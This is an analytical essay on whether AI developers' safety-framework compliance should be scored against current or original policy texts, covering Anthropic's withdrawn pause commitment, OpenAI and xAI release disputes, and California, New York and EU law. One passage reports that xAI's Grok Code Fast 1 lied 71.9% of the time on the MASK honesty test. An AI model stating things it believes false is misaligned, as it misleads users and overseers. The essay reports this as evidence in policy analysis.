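Let S mean that Anthropic applies the required safeguards, C that a competitor has created the situation described, and D that Anthropic makes the acknowledgement and argues for regulation. The promise in version 2 was then:

S, or (C and D)

Anthropic would have kept this promise if it had lowered its safeguards when C was true and had also done D, but it would have broken the promise if it had lowered them without telling anyone or when no competitor had acted recklessly. A scorer using version 2 would reach the same result even after a later revision, because version 2 already included the exception.

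Anthropic did not use the clause. In version 3.0, it worries that one developer might pause while others carried on without strong protections, and adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Karnofsky says he preferred to rewrite the policy because he thought invoking the clause would alarm nobody, since the evidence of danger would still be ambiguous. He also expected other developers to conclude that they could scrap such commitments once these became inconvenient, and thought that running the old safeguards alongside the new roadmap would confuse people inside the company.

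These may be good reasons for a revision, but they are not the conditions in section 7.1.7, so version 3.0 depends on Anthropic's general power to revise. Mowshowitz observes that the company is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first, which the clause did not cover. He accepts that "technically they reserved the right" to make the change. The revision ended the promise in version 2, which using the clause would have kept.

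METR had proposed a stricter clause in 2023. In the passage Karnofsky quotes, a developer could continue only after exhausting other ways of preventing the danger. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a competitor clause too. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI would breach its current text if it lowered its safeguards to match a competitor's without saying so, and a scorer can check for the public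 acknowledgement.

Even a clause this careful allows standards to sink, because each developer can lower its own to just above those of the least careful developer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk relative to competitors, as several developers do, could let standards weaken collectively over time. Google DeepMind first added its allowance for competitors' risk in version 3.0, so it cannot excuse a departure from what the company promised in version 2.0.

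### Which version has legal force

Three recent legal texts deal with frameworks, and all three concern the version in force. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to write, implement, publish and comply with a framework. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including a company's failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill was amended to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

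SB 53 sets no baseline year and does not require a developer to honour an earlier version of its framework. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define the term, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material.

The 30 days would allow a company to adopt a change on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the change on 1 July. The statute does not settle which text governs the release. A scorer should use the text that was public on 2 June. The argument for the version in force depends on readers having notice, and nobody outside the company could have known about the new wording that day.

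New York has copied most of this. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same duty to comply and the same 30-day rule. It requires slightly more of the framework itself, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first.

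The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show this by other means. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for these models began on 2 August 2026. The measures that METR quotes include an assessment, at least once a year in most cases, of whether the company's framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it.

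| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to implementing it |
| Duty when the framework changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Same | Record how and why it changed, with a version number and date; give the EU's AI Office access within five business days |
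| What the public sees | Framework, with permitted redactions | Framework, with permitted redactions | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Limit on weakening | Must cover ten subjects, at no set strength | Same ten subjects, in detail | Must remain "at least state-of-the-art" |

None of these texts forbids a developer from weakening a provision. In California and New York, a company would find it hard to delete a whole subject, such as its use of outside assessors, because it must describe what it does about that subject. But it could still replace a promise to use outside assessors with a statement that it will consider using them.

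The EU's requirement is the only one of the three that sets a general standard of quality, and it could block some weakenings. A signatory that fell behind good practice elsewhere would break its commitment even if it had logged the change and given a reason. But the standard is the state of the art, so a company that had been ahead of its competitors could weaken its practices to match theirs. If the whole industry relaxed a practice, a signatory could argue that the standard had dropped too.

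Legislators had a reason to leave developers this freedom. Gallagher of the Midas Project reports that Dean Ball regards the lack of prescriptive rules in SB 53 as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. The legal texts therefore support scoring against the version in force to judge whether a company complied with the law. They are less useful for judging whether its promises have become weaker, which neither state set out to measure.

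### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Another question is which document the legal duty applies to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that this document would be its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

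The Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, objects to this arrangement. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy. She says it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them, so only Anthropic's vague commitments are legally enforceable, not its detailed ones. She thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the document to be easy to pass.

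Anthropic says it keeps two documents so that the voluntary policy can reflect what it believes best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. This is fair, because the company's lawyers would have good reason to remove ambitious sentences if each one could lead to a fine. But by the same reasoning, we should expect the enforceable document to be the cautious one, which is close to Gallagher's complaint. The difference between the documents is not enough to establish her claim about the company's intentions.

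SB 53 did not protect the commitment to pause in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, though a reader could reasonably have expected that policy to become the enforceable text. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it cited the policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise, and said developers would be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks. When it announced its compliance framework, it added that the law ensures companies cannot abandon these practices "quietly". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly removed the commitment to pause from the voluntary policy.

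The California statute may cover the voluntary policy at least partly. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic could violate that prohibition by falsely claiming to have followed its voluntary policy, even if breaking the policy carried no penalty. The statute also defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Attorney General might argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy qualifies, whatever Anthropic calls it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear".

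A scorer who relies on the version in force has to name the document as well as the date. It is better to score the two Anthropic documents separately, because a combined compliance rate would let easily kept legal provisions offset failures under the voluntary policy. The same applies to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex

Two releases show what the standard catches when a company has not amended its text first. The first is xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1. By Gallagher's account, a framework xAI published in August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models state things that contradict their own beliefs. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

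xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models often do. That is a good reason to want the rule to cover coding models, but whether it did cover them depends on the wording. If the August text contained no exception for specialised models, a scorer should record a breach. A company cannot supply the exception afterwards, since an unpublished exception is an amendment that nobody had notice of.

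xAI might have had a better defence in the phrase "may utilize" in its introduction, which, taken literally, would turn the 50% limit into an option. But a specific rule against deployment should normally prevail over a general phrase in an introduction, or there would be little point in stating a number. On this reading the standard works well. The wording was a week old and the result exceeded the limit by 21.9 percentage points, so nobody needs to consult an earlier draft. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a reported 49%, just inside the limit.

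The OpenAI case is less clear. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI stated in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

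OpenAI said in its defence that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

A sentence of the framework quoted by METR requires any High system to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. The sentence does not mention autonomy, but it does not settle the matter alone, because "associated" leaves some room for debate about which risks come with a given classification. A bigger problem for OpenAI is that it admitted it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on a condition it could not reliably detect, and it is hard to see why a company would write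 such a safety rule.

I would therefore treat the breach as probable but disputed.

A scorer could record it that way, or could settle doubts against the company, which could have written a clearer sentence. Either policy is defensible if the scorer applies it to every developer. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

SB 53 was in effect by then, so California's Attorney General could in principle have taken up the question if the Preparedness Framework was the document OpenAI relied on for compliance. The good-faith exception would have given OpenAI limited protection, because it covers reasonable statements, such as a claim to have activated safeguards, but not a failure to comply with the framework itself.

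### Amending first

The main objection to this standard is that a developer can nearly always amend its text before it acts. If xAI had raised its limit from 50% to 75% the day before it released Grok Code Fast 1, a scorer using the version in force would have recorded compliance for the same model with the same result. The companies scored as noncompliant will therefore mostly be those that were too careless or hurried to amend their text first.

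Disclosure duties partly answer this, because a developer that has to explain a change in public may decide against it. Karnofsky offers some evidence. He reports that when staff at Anthropic discussed changing the safeguards on its models, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report on them. He thinks this discourages changes that increase risk but doesn't rule them out. His evidence comes from one company, whose staff and critics follow such reports unusually closely, and a developer that cares less about embarrassment would feel less pressure.

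The legal duties are also weaker than they may appear. California and New York require a developer to justify an amendment, but no official has to accept the justification, and the developer could lawfully cite competitors moving faster. Neither state makes the developer wait between publishing an amendment and acting on it. In the opening example, the developer could publish its deletion and its reasons on 24 June and release the untested model a week later. The EU's changelog would make the deletion easier to find. The AI Office could object if the new framework fell below the state of the art, but the signatory would not have to wait before acting on it.

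Disclosure gives a scorer the new wording, a stated reason for the change and, if someone has kept a copy, the old wording. That is enough to show that the developer removed a promise a week before it would have broken it. But a scorer who lowers the developer's mark for this is no longer scoring against the version in force.

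## Scoring against the original text

A scorer who marks a developer down for deleting a promise a week before it fell due is holding the developer to words it has withdrawn. The case for doing so comes from ordinary ideas about promising:

1. A developer that publishes a commitment invites other people to rely on it.
2. Some of them do.
3. The developer cannot cancel the commitment alone, because only the people who received a promise can release the one who made it.
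4. If the developer cancels it anyway and then acts against it, it has not kept its promise.
5. So a scorer who wants to know whether developers keep their promises should use the original text.

The claim about release needs the most defence, since every developer reserves the power to revise.

### Reliance and release

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an account of why promises bind. Suppose Ann deliberately leads Ben to expect that she will do something. She knows he wants to be sure of it, she means to assure him, and both of them understand this. On Scanlon's account, Ann must then do it unless Ben releases her or she has some special justification. Thomas Hobbes had already written in *Leviathan* (1651) that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound," which implies that Ann would not be bound if she could release herself.

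Scanlon also describes a weaker duty, for cases where Ann has raised Ben's expectations without promising anything. She must take reasonable steps to prevent him from losing out as a result, and a timely warning may be enough. Much of the dispute over Anthropic's policy is about which of these duties the company had. If it only raised expectations, it could meet its duty by announcing the change early and explaining it, but even a candid announcement could not release it from a promise.

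The argument does not depend heavily on reliance, because a promise can be broken even when nobody relied on it. Someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't turn up has broken the promise even if the neighbour had quietly arranged for somebody else to do it. Reliance explains why people are hurt when a developer withdraws a commitment, but a scorer does not have to find a person who changed jobs because of the commitment.

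Release is harder to apply to a public document. A neighbour can say "never mind", but a safety framework is addressed to nobody in particular, and the employees, customers, investors and legislators who read it would not all agree to a change. Anthropic's board consults a body of trustees before approving a change, but both are part of the company's own governance. Taken literally, the premise would therefore bind a developer forever to a sentence it wrote in 2023, which is absurd.

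The argument still holds if it claims only that changing a promise differs from keeping it, and leaves open whether the developer was entitled to make the change. A man who misses lunch with a friend to take his child to hospital has done nothing wrong, but he has not kept the lunch date. A scorer can also presume that the developer has been released from a provision if everyone who relied on it would plausibly agree to the change, as when the developer replaces an obsolete test with a better one.

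US consumer law already treats some one-sided changes this way. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned AI companies that they might be breaking the law if they loosened their data practices and told customers only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to their privacy policies. The FTC had brought a similar case in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, began renting it out, and then rewrote its policy to allow this. The settlement barred Gateway from applying such changes to information it had already collected unless the customers agreed.

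The comparison with safety frameworks is only partial. Gateway's customers had already handed over their data under the old terms, whereas a framework mostly governs models that do not exist yet. An engineer who joined a company because of its safety promises also gave it years of work under the old terms, but the company cannot return those years by asking for consent. The FTC was also warning about quiet changes, and the most disputed revision of a safety framework so far was very public.

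### Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of new models, or delay their release, if its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz). When it revised the policy in October 2024, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That commitment lasted until 24 February 2026.

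In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. It says of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The gap can be large. For a model that could help expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 package to more kinds of use for such a model.

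A duty to delay remains in an appendix about competitors. It covers only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into a single year.

| Situation | What version 3.0 requires of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
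| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| At least one of those competitors cannot make that argument | No duty to delay. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies on the comparison to go ahead, it must publish its analysis and get approval from its board and trustees |

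The last row shows the main loss. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop if its safeguards were not ready, with a narrow exception for when competitors were reckless. Under the new policy, one careless competitor is enough to remove that duty. Anthropic thought this situation "likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

Anthropic attributes the change to several problems. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. But the evidence about biological weapons stayed ambiguous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had also shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND describes its highest security level,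 designed to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic adds that it could have defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. It deserves some credit for not doing so. If it had, a scorer using the version in force would have kept recording compliance, and outsiders would have found the retreat much harder to see.

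Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that it was making a U-turn. He said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on published risk assessments but worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Losing a threshold also makes compliance harder to score, because a rule with a definite trigger is much easier to check than a company's weighing of risks against benefits.

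The revision fits the definition of a pre-emptive weakening because it permits conduct that the old text forbade and, by Anthropic's account, came before the higher safety levels applied. The margin may have been small. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about misalignment risks, not a pause, but the announcement shows how quickly the company's models were approaching the policy's limits.

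Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, it made explicit that it may pause even when the policy does not require it to. In version 3.4, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the appendix. This does not restore the old duty, because Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it.

Two of the revisions also affect when the remaining duties to delay might begin. The February wording about compressing two years of progress could have meant that AI doubled the overall pace of progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first reading, which is probably harder to meet because progress also depends on computing power. In version 3.4, it added that AI tools do not cross the threshold if they only offset a slowdown from other causes, however large their contribution. These may be honest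 clarifications, since the original wording was ambiguous, but both make a later trigger more likely.

Version 3.4 also weakened a provision less than five months old. In February Anthropic promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who held regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, with minimally redacted copies for the others. It explained that the company was growing and that some of the information was highly sensitive. Other changes strengthened commitments, such as version 3.2 giving the trustees power to request outside reviews of the reports and to approve the reviewers.

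### The dispute over version 3.0

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz, who collects many of the exchanges, agrees that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on, though he thanks the company for admitting the change in advance.

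A critic complained that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause sentence and told the critic that he had evidently not read the policy. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause.

After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger defended that reply. He said he had claimed only that the text drew clear lines, which was true, not that Anthropic would never redraw them. He now thinks people should put less weight on such policies, because their success depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he no longer expects.

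His distinction is sound, but if a company may move a clear line before reaching it, the line does not tell critics when the company would actually pause. Habryka's strongest point is that the company benefited from leaving out this possibility. People who doubted that the policy would bind the company were confidently dismissed, and the commitment made working at Anthropic look more acceptable to people worried about AI.

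The most useful evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks version 3.0 is an improvement. He says that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement that merits criticism, and counts himself among those who acted poorly. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, suggested that Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people concerned about safety, Thomas agreed that they played some role but thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He also thinks Hubinger's comment is a poor example of the problem because Habryka took it out of context. Thomas had no obvious reason to concede so much, so his account is more persuasive than either side's reading of Hubinger's comment.

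Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answers the argument about reliance well. He accepts that there is probably some truth in the claim that people made career decisions because of the promise, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who acted on it. He also says he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal of such policies, and always expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. Habryka himself agrees that Karnofsky has been consistent about this over the years. But one adviser's consistent views don't establish what the company promised, especially as Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it wrote the first version.

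His defence of the revision is more general. He wants people to judge a change on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad. He thinks that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look deluded and encourage its competitors. He does not rule out such a pause, but he has little confidence that anyone could specify the right conditions for it in advance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made a similar argument in October 2026 when the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among his complaints about the company. As Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly things Anthropic had done for safety, including its strict safeguards against biological misuse.

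Under Scanlon's two duties, the dispute is narrower than its tone suggests. Karnofsky treats the policy as a serious statement of plans, which the company could change if it gave people notice and reasons. Habryka treats it as a promise. The company's stated power to revise the policy supports Karnofsky's reading. But on balance the evidence supports calling it a promise, because the company wrote "we commit to pause" and its employees reinforced that impression with assurances when people asked.

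Anthropic may have fallen short even of the weaker duty. Thomas recalls that staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, more than a year before outsiders learned of the change. An earlier public warning would have helped people deciding whether to join or support the company. However, the board approved the final changes only shortly before publication, and a company can reasonably hesitate to announce a decision before making it.

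Anthropic has withdrawn the promise, but to break it in conduct, the company would have to train or release a model without the safeguards that the old policy required. Karnofsky said in February that he did not think Anthropic had yet gone ahead with a high-risk system. Contract law sometimes lets a party sue before performance is due. In *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853), a courier had been hired to start on 1 June, but his employer wrote in May to say that he had changed his mind, and an English court allowed the courier to sue. But that employer had refused to perform, whereas Anthropic has said only that it no longer promises to pause. A scorer should therefore record the 2023 commitment as withdrawn, and as broken only if later conduct violates it.

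Later conduct may also satisfy the 2023 text. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company held back its newest model on 30 November 2026 so that researchers could develop new protections. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause applies to the general release of new advanced models. The 2023 text called for such a pause when safety work fell behind. The current policy left the decision to Anthropic unless one of the situations in the appendix applied.

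A scorer using the original text should credit the delay, because the standard applies to what the developer did, whether or not the old sentence is still on its website. One delay does not show that Anthropic will stop every time the old policy would have required it, and this one concerned only release, while the old text also covered training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing to do so in November, and under version 1.0 its own commitment would also have required it.

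Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is unclear whether he would consider six weeks long enough.

### The "outdated" promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's smaller promise in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 is easier to score. When the company released Claude Opus 4 without having published the promised tests, its spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated".

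This reply shows that Anthropic had broken no rule then in force, which is a complete answer for a scorer who uses that version, but it does not answer Obsolete's question. Suppose a builder promises to show a client the plans for the upper floor before finishing the ground floor. If the client asks for the plans once the ground floor is done and the builder replies that the schedule is outdated, the client knows the schedule changed but still has no plans.

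The spokesperson also disputed that Anthropic could update its policy at any time, citing the company's formal process for changes, though the page listing the policy's versions did not explicitly mention this change. Anthropic's best argument is probably the one in its changelog, that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, which is a reason to think the change was wise.

The promise mattered more than its wording suggests, because without it the commitment to pause had no precise trigger at the next level. Hubinger defended the original policy in part by arguing that Anthropic had committed to develop the conditions that would halt scaling beyond ASL-3 by the time it got there. Anthropic dropped the promise to develop those conditions in March 2025 and the commitment to pause eleven months later. The higher levels were still largely undefined by then, so it would have been hard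 to show that the company had failed to meet its standard for them.

A scorer using the 2023 text should record the promise to define ASL-4 as not kept, and note that Anthropic may have had definitions it did not publish. A scorer using the version in force would have nothing to record. Obsolete accepts that a company should be able to revise a safety plan as it learns, but says the company should distinguish clarifying a detail from reneging on a commitment. Scoring against the original text shows that distinction even when the developer does not draw it.

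### When the original was a mistake

Developers wrote some of their early provisions badly, and those should not be kept. Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to test often but less thoroughly. A scorer who applied the 2023 text would record a failure each time the company took the full six months, even if the tests had improved. Over several years, obsolete rules like this could lower a careful developer's score.

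Presumed release handles the clearest cases. People who relied on the three-month rule wanted to know about dangerous capabilities in time, and many would accept fewer tests if those tests were more likely to find such capabilities. The same people would be less likely to release a developer from a promise because keeping it had become expensive. Scorers will disagree about the cases in between, and the developer's own explanation is not enough to settle them.

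It also helps to separate whether a change was justified from whether the developer kept its promise. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still thinks the company should answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz observes that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to honour the old commitments merely because it made them, if that would mean a senseless pause. Anthropic's defenders and these two critics are therefore surprisingly close on whether the company should have kept the old policy.

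A tally that combines whether a developer kept a provision with whether changing it was justified will mislead readers. If the scorer excuses every change that seems wise, the result depends on the scorer's opinions about competition, regulation and the danger of particular models. If the scorer labels every departure a betrayal, readers cannot tell a developer that corrected a bad test from one that abandoned a good safeguard. The practical solution is to record whether the developer kept the provision and, separately, the reason it gave for any change and whether the scorer accepts that reason.

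A broken promise should be scored as broken even if the developer had a good reason for breaking it. This may seem harsh on a developer that behaved well, but excusing the breach would do more harm to its credibility. If a good reason counted as keeping a promise, a report that the company had kept all its promises could mean only that it had kept some and had persuaded the scorer that it had good reasons for breaking the others.

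### Later strengthening

A scorer who reads only the 2023 documents will miss anything a developer has added since. For instance, the first version of Anthropic's policy contained no published safety roadmap. In February 2026 the company set a goal of being at least as good as the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months before the target date.

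The problem is easy to fix for new provisions. A scorer can treat the first version of each provision as its original text, so that a promise first made in 2026 enters the count in 2026. The archive of completed roadmap goals already preserves the wording each goal had on the day Anthropic set it. These goals are not firm commitments, so a scorer still has to decide whether to count them.

Strengthening an existing provision is harder to credit. Suppose a developer promises one outside test for each model, later raises this to three, and then carries out two. A scorer who looks only at the original text will report full compliance, even though the developer broke its current promise. The developer will also have gained a reputation for the stronger promise without keeping it. The original text is good for detecting weakened commitments, but used alone it lets a developer break its newer,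 stricter rules without penalty.

### Penalising the developers that promise most

Stein-Perlman raised a different worry about a proposed public wall of shame for companies that backpedal. Such a list would discourage companies from making substantial promises that outsiders can check. It would also make the wrong companies look worst, because a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some of them tends to be better than one that never makes any.

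Suppose one developer makes twenty demanding promises and keeps fifteen, while another makes two easy ones and keeps both. The first scores 75% and the second 100%, although the first may have done far more to reduce risk. This can happen under any standard, but scoring against the original text makes it worse, because under the version in force the first developer could delete the other five promises before breaking them and also score 100%.

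The person who had suggested the list then proposed a table that distinguishes actions a company never promised, actions it promised, and actions it takes. Making a promise would count as better than silence. This answers part of the worry, and a scorer could add a mark for promises the company has withdrawn. Stein-Perlman thought the table was progress but replied that nearly all commitments are too vague and that "words-about-the-future are cheap". He thinks finding out how well a company is preparing for the dangers matters more than finding out whether it complies with its own policy.

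He may be right about priorities, but the ease of making promises is also a reason to use the original text. If a developer can drop a commitment without hurting its record, the commitment gives outsiders little information about what the developer will do. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in reply to Karnofsky, who had complained about people treating the policy's provisions as hard commitments. Mowshowitz says the expectation that people would be angry if Anthropic broke them was exactly what enforced them.

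Some loss of promises may therefore be acceptable. A developer that stops making promises because someone will check them has accurately shown outsiders how far it was willing to bind itself. The loss is worse when a developer that would have kept most of an ambitious list publishes nothing, because its staff also lose a target. Karnofsky says Anthropic became much better at resisting jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses than it would have been without something like its policy. No one has measured how often scoring deters such promises, so the size of this loss is unknown. Publishing the number and difficulty of the promises kept alongside the compliance rate would at least reduce it.

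### A promise with a stated exit

Developers can also reply that they never made the unconditional promise the scorer wants to enforce. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, so on this view it promised to pause unless it first changed the policy by the announced procedure. Because it followed that procedure, it kept its word.

In contract law, a promise is illusory if the speaker remains free to choose whether to perform it, as when someone offers to sell a car "if I still feel like it on Friday". A developer that could drop any provision at will would likewise have made no commitment, so it could not have broken one, and a scorer should leave its provisions out of the count. The developer cannot take credit for a commitment while it is easy to keep and then call it a statement of intent when it becomes difficult.

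Most frameworks fall somewhere between a firm promise and an illusory one, and courts have dealt with similar cases. In 2002 the Texas Supreme Court upheld an arbitration agreement that the employer, Halliburton, could change. The court found that the promise was not illusory, because Halliburton had to give ten days' notice before ending the agreement and could not apply a change to disputes it already knew about. In 2009 a federal court in Texas refused to enforce an arbitration clause that Blockbuster could change at any time, even for earlier disputes.

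By that comparison, Anthropic can leave its commitments fairly easily. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and nothing in the procedure protects people who relied on the old one. Still, Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year of work to get it, so he rejects the idea that the company can revise its policy whenever it wants. That difficulty is real, but it is all internal to the company, and outsiders have no way to insist on it.

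How a developer described the exit also matters. When the FTC judges whether a statement is deceptive, it considers the overall impression on a reasonable person, and accurate fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline. In 2023 Anthropic put its commitment to pause in large bold type on the second page. According to Mowshowitz, the company also led readers to believe it would set a higher bar for changing its commitments than it eventually did. A reader could reasonably have expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more without expecting it to withdraw its commitment to pause when those safeguards were not ready.

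The reply therefore works best for a developer that states the exceptions to its commitment as prominently as the commitment itself. If a company writes that it will pause only while its competitors do the same, a scorer should record no failure if it carries on while a competitor does. Anthropic's appendix on competitors is now close to this form, but Anthropic's 2023 sentence was not. A scorer who reads the later exceptions into that sentence is no longer using the original text.

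## Which text existing AI tallies use

Several organisations grade AI developers on their safety promises. All have had to deal with promises that change, but few have published a rule for doing so. None of the main tallies measures a company's conduct against the first version of its own framework. Most grade a recent text, and those that use a fixed text take it from a government initiative, which the companies signed but cannot edit.

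### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope. For the summer edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as safety frameworks, current harms and information sharing. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six results to get an overall grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

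For the safety frameworks domain, reviewers worked from sheets summarising recent versions of each company's documents. Google DeepMind's sheet covered version 3.1 (17 April 2026). Meta's sheets covered its July 2025 framework and its newer Advanced AI Scaling Framework (7 April 2026). Anthropic's covered version 3.2, although version 3.3 had taken effect eight days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. An index published twice a year will often lag behind a company that revises its policy almost monthly.

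The institute explains how it chose indicators, companies and evidence, but it gives no rule for commitments that a company has amended or deleted. Reviewers still saw some of the old wording. The sheet on Google DeepMind's version 3.1 names the councils that the company dropped in version 3.0, and the sheet on Anthropic describes the planned yearly outside review as a positive change from earlier commitments. A reviewer could therefore mark a company down for a retreat or disregard it. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much any retreat counted.

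Two of the institute's findings about Anthropic seem to conflict. Under its indicator for the Seoul commitments, it records that Anthropic has published a framework and "substantially implemented" it. But one of its headline findings is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause.

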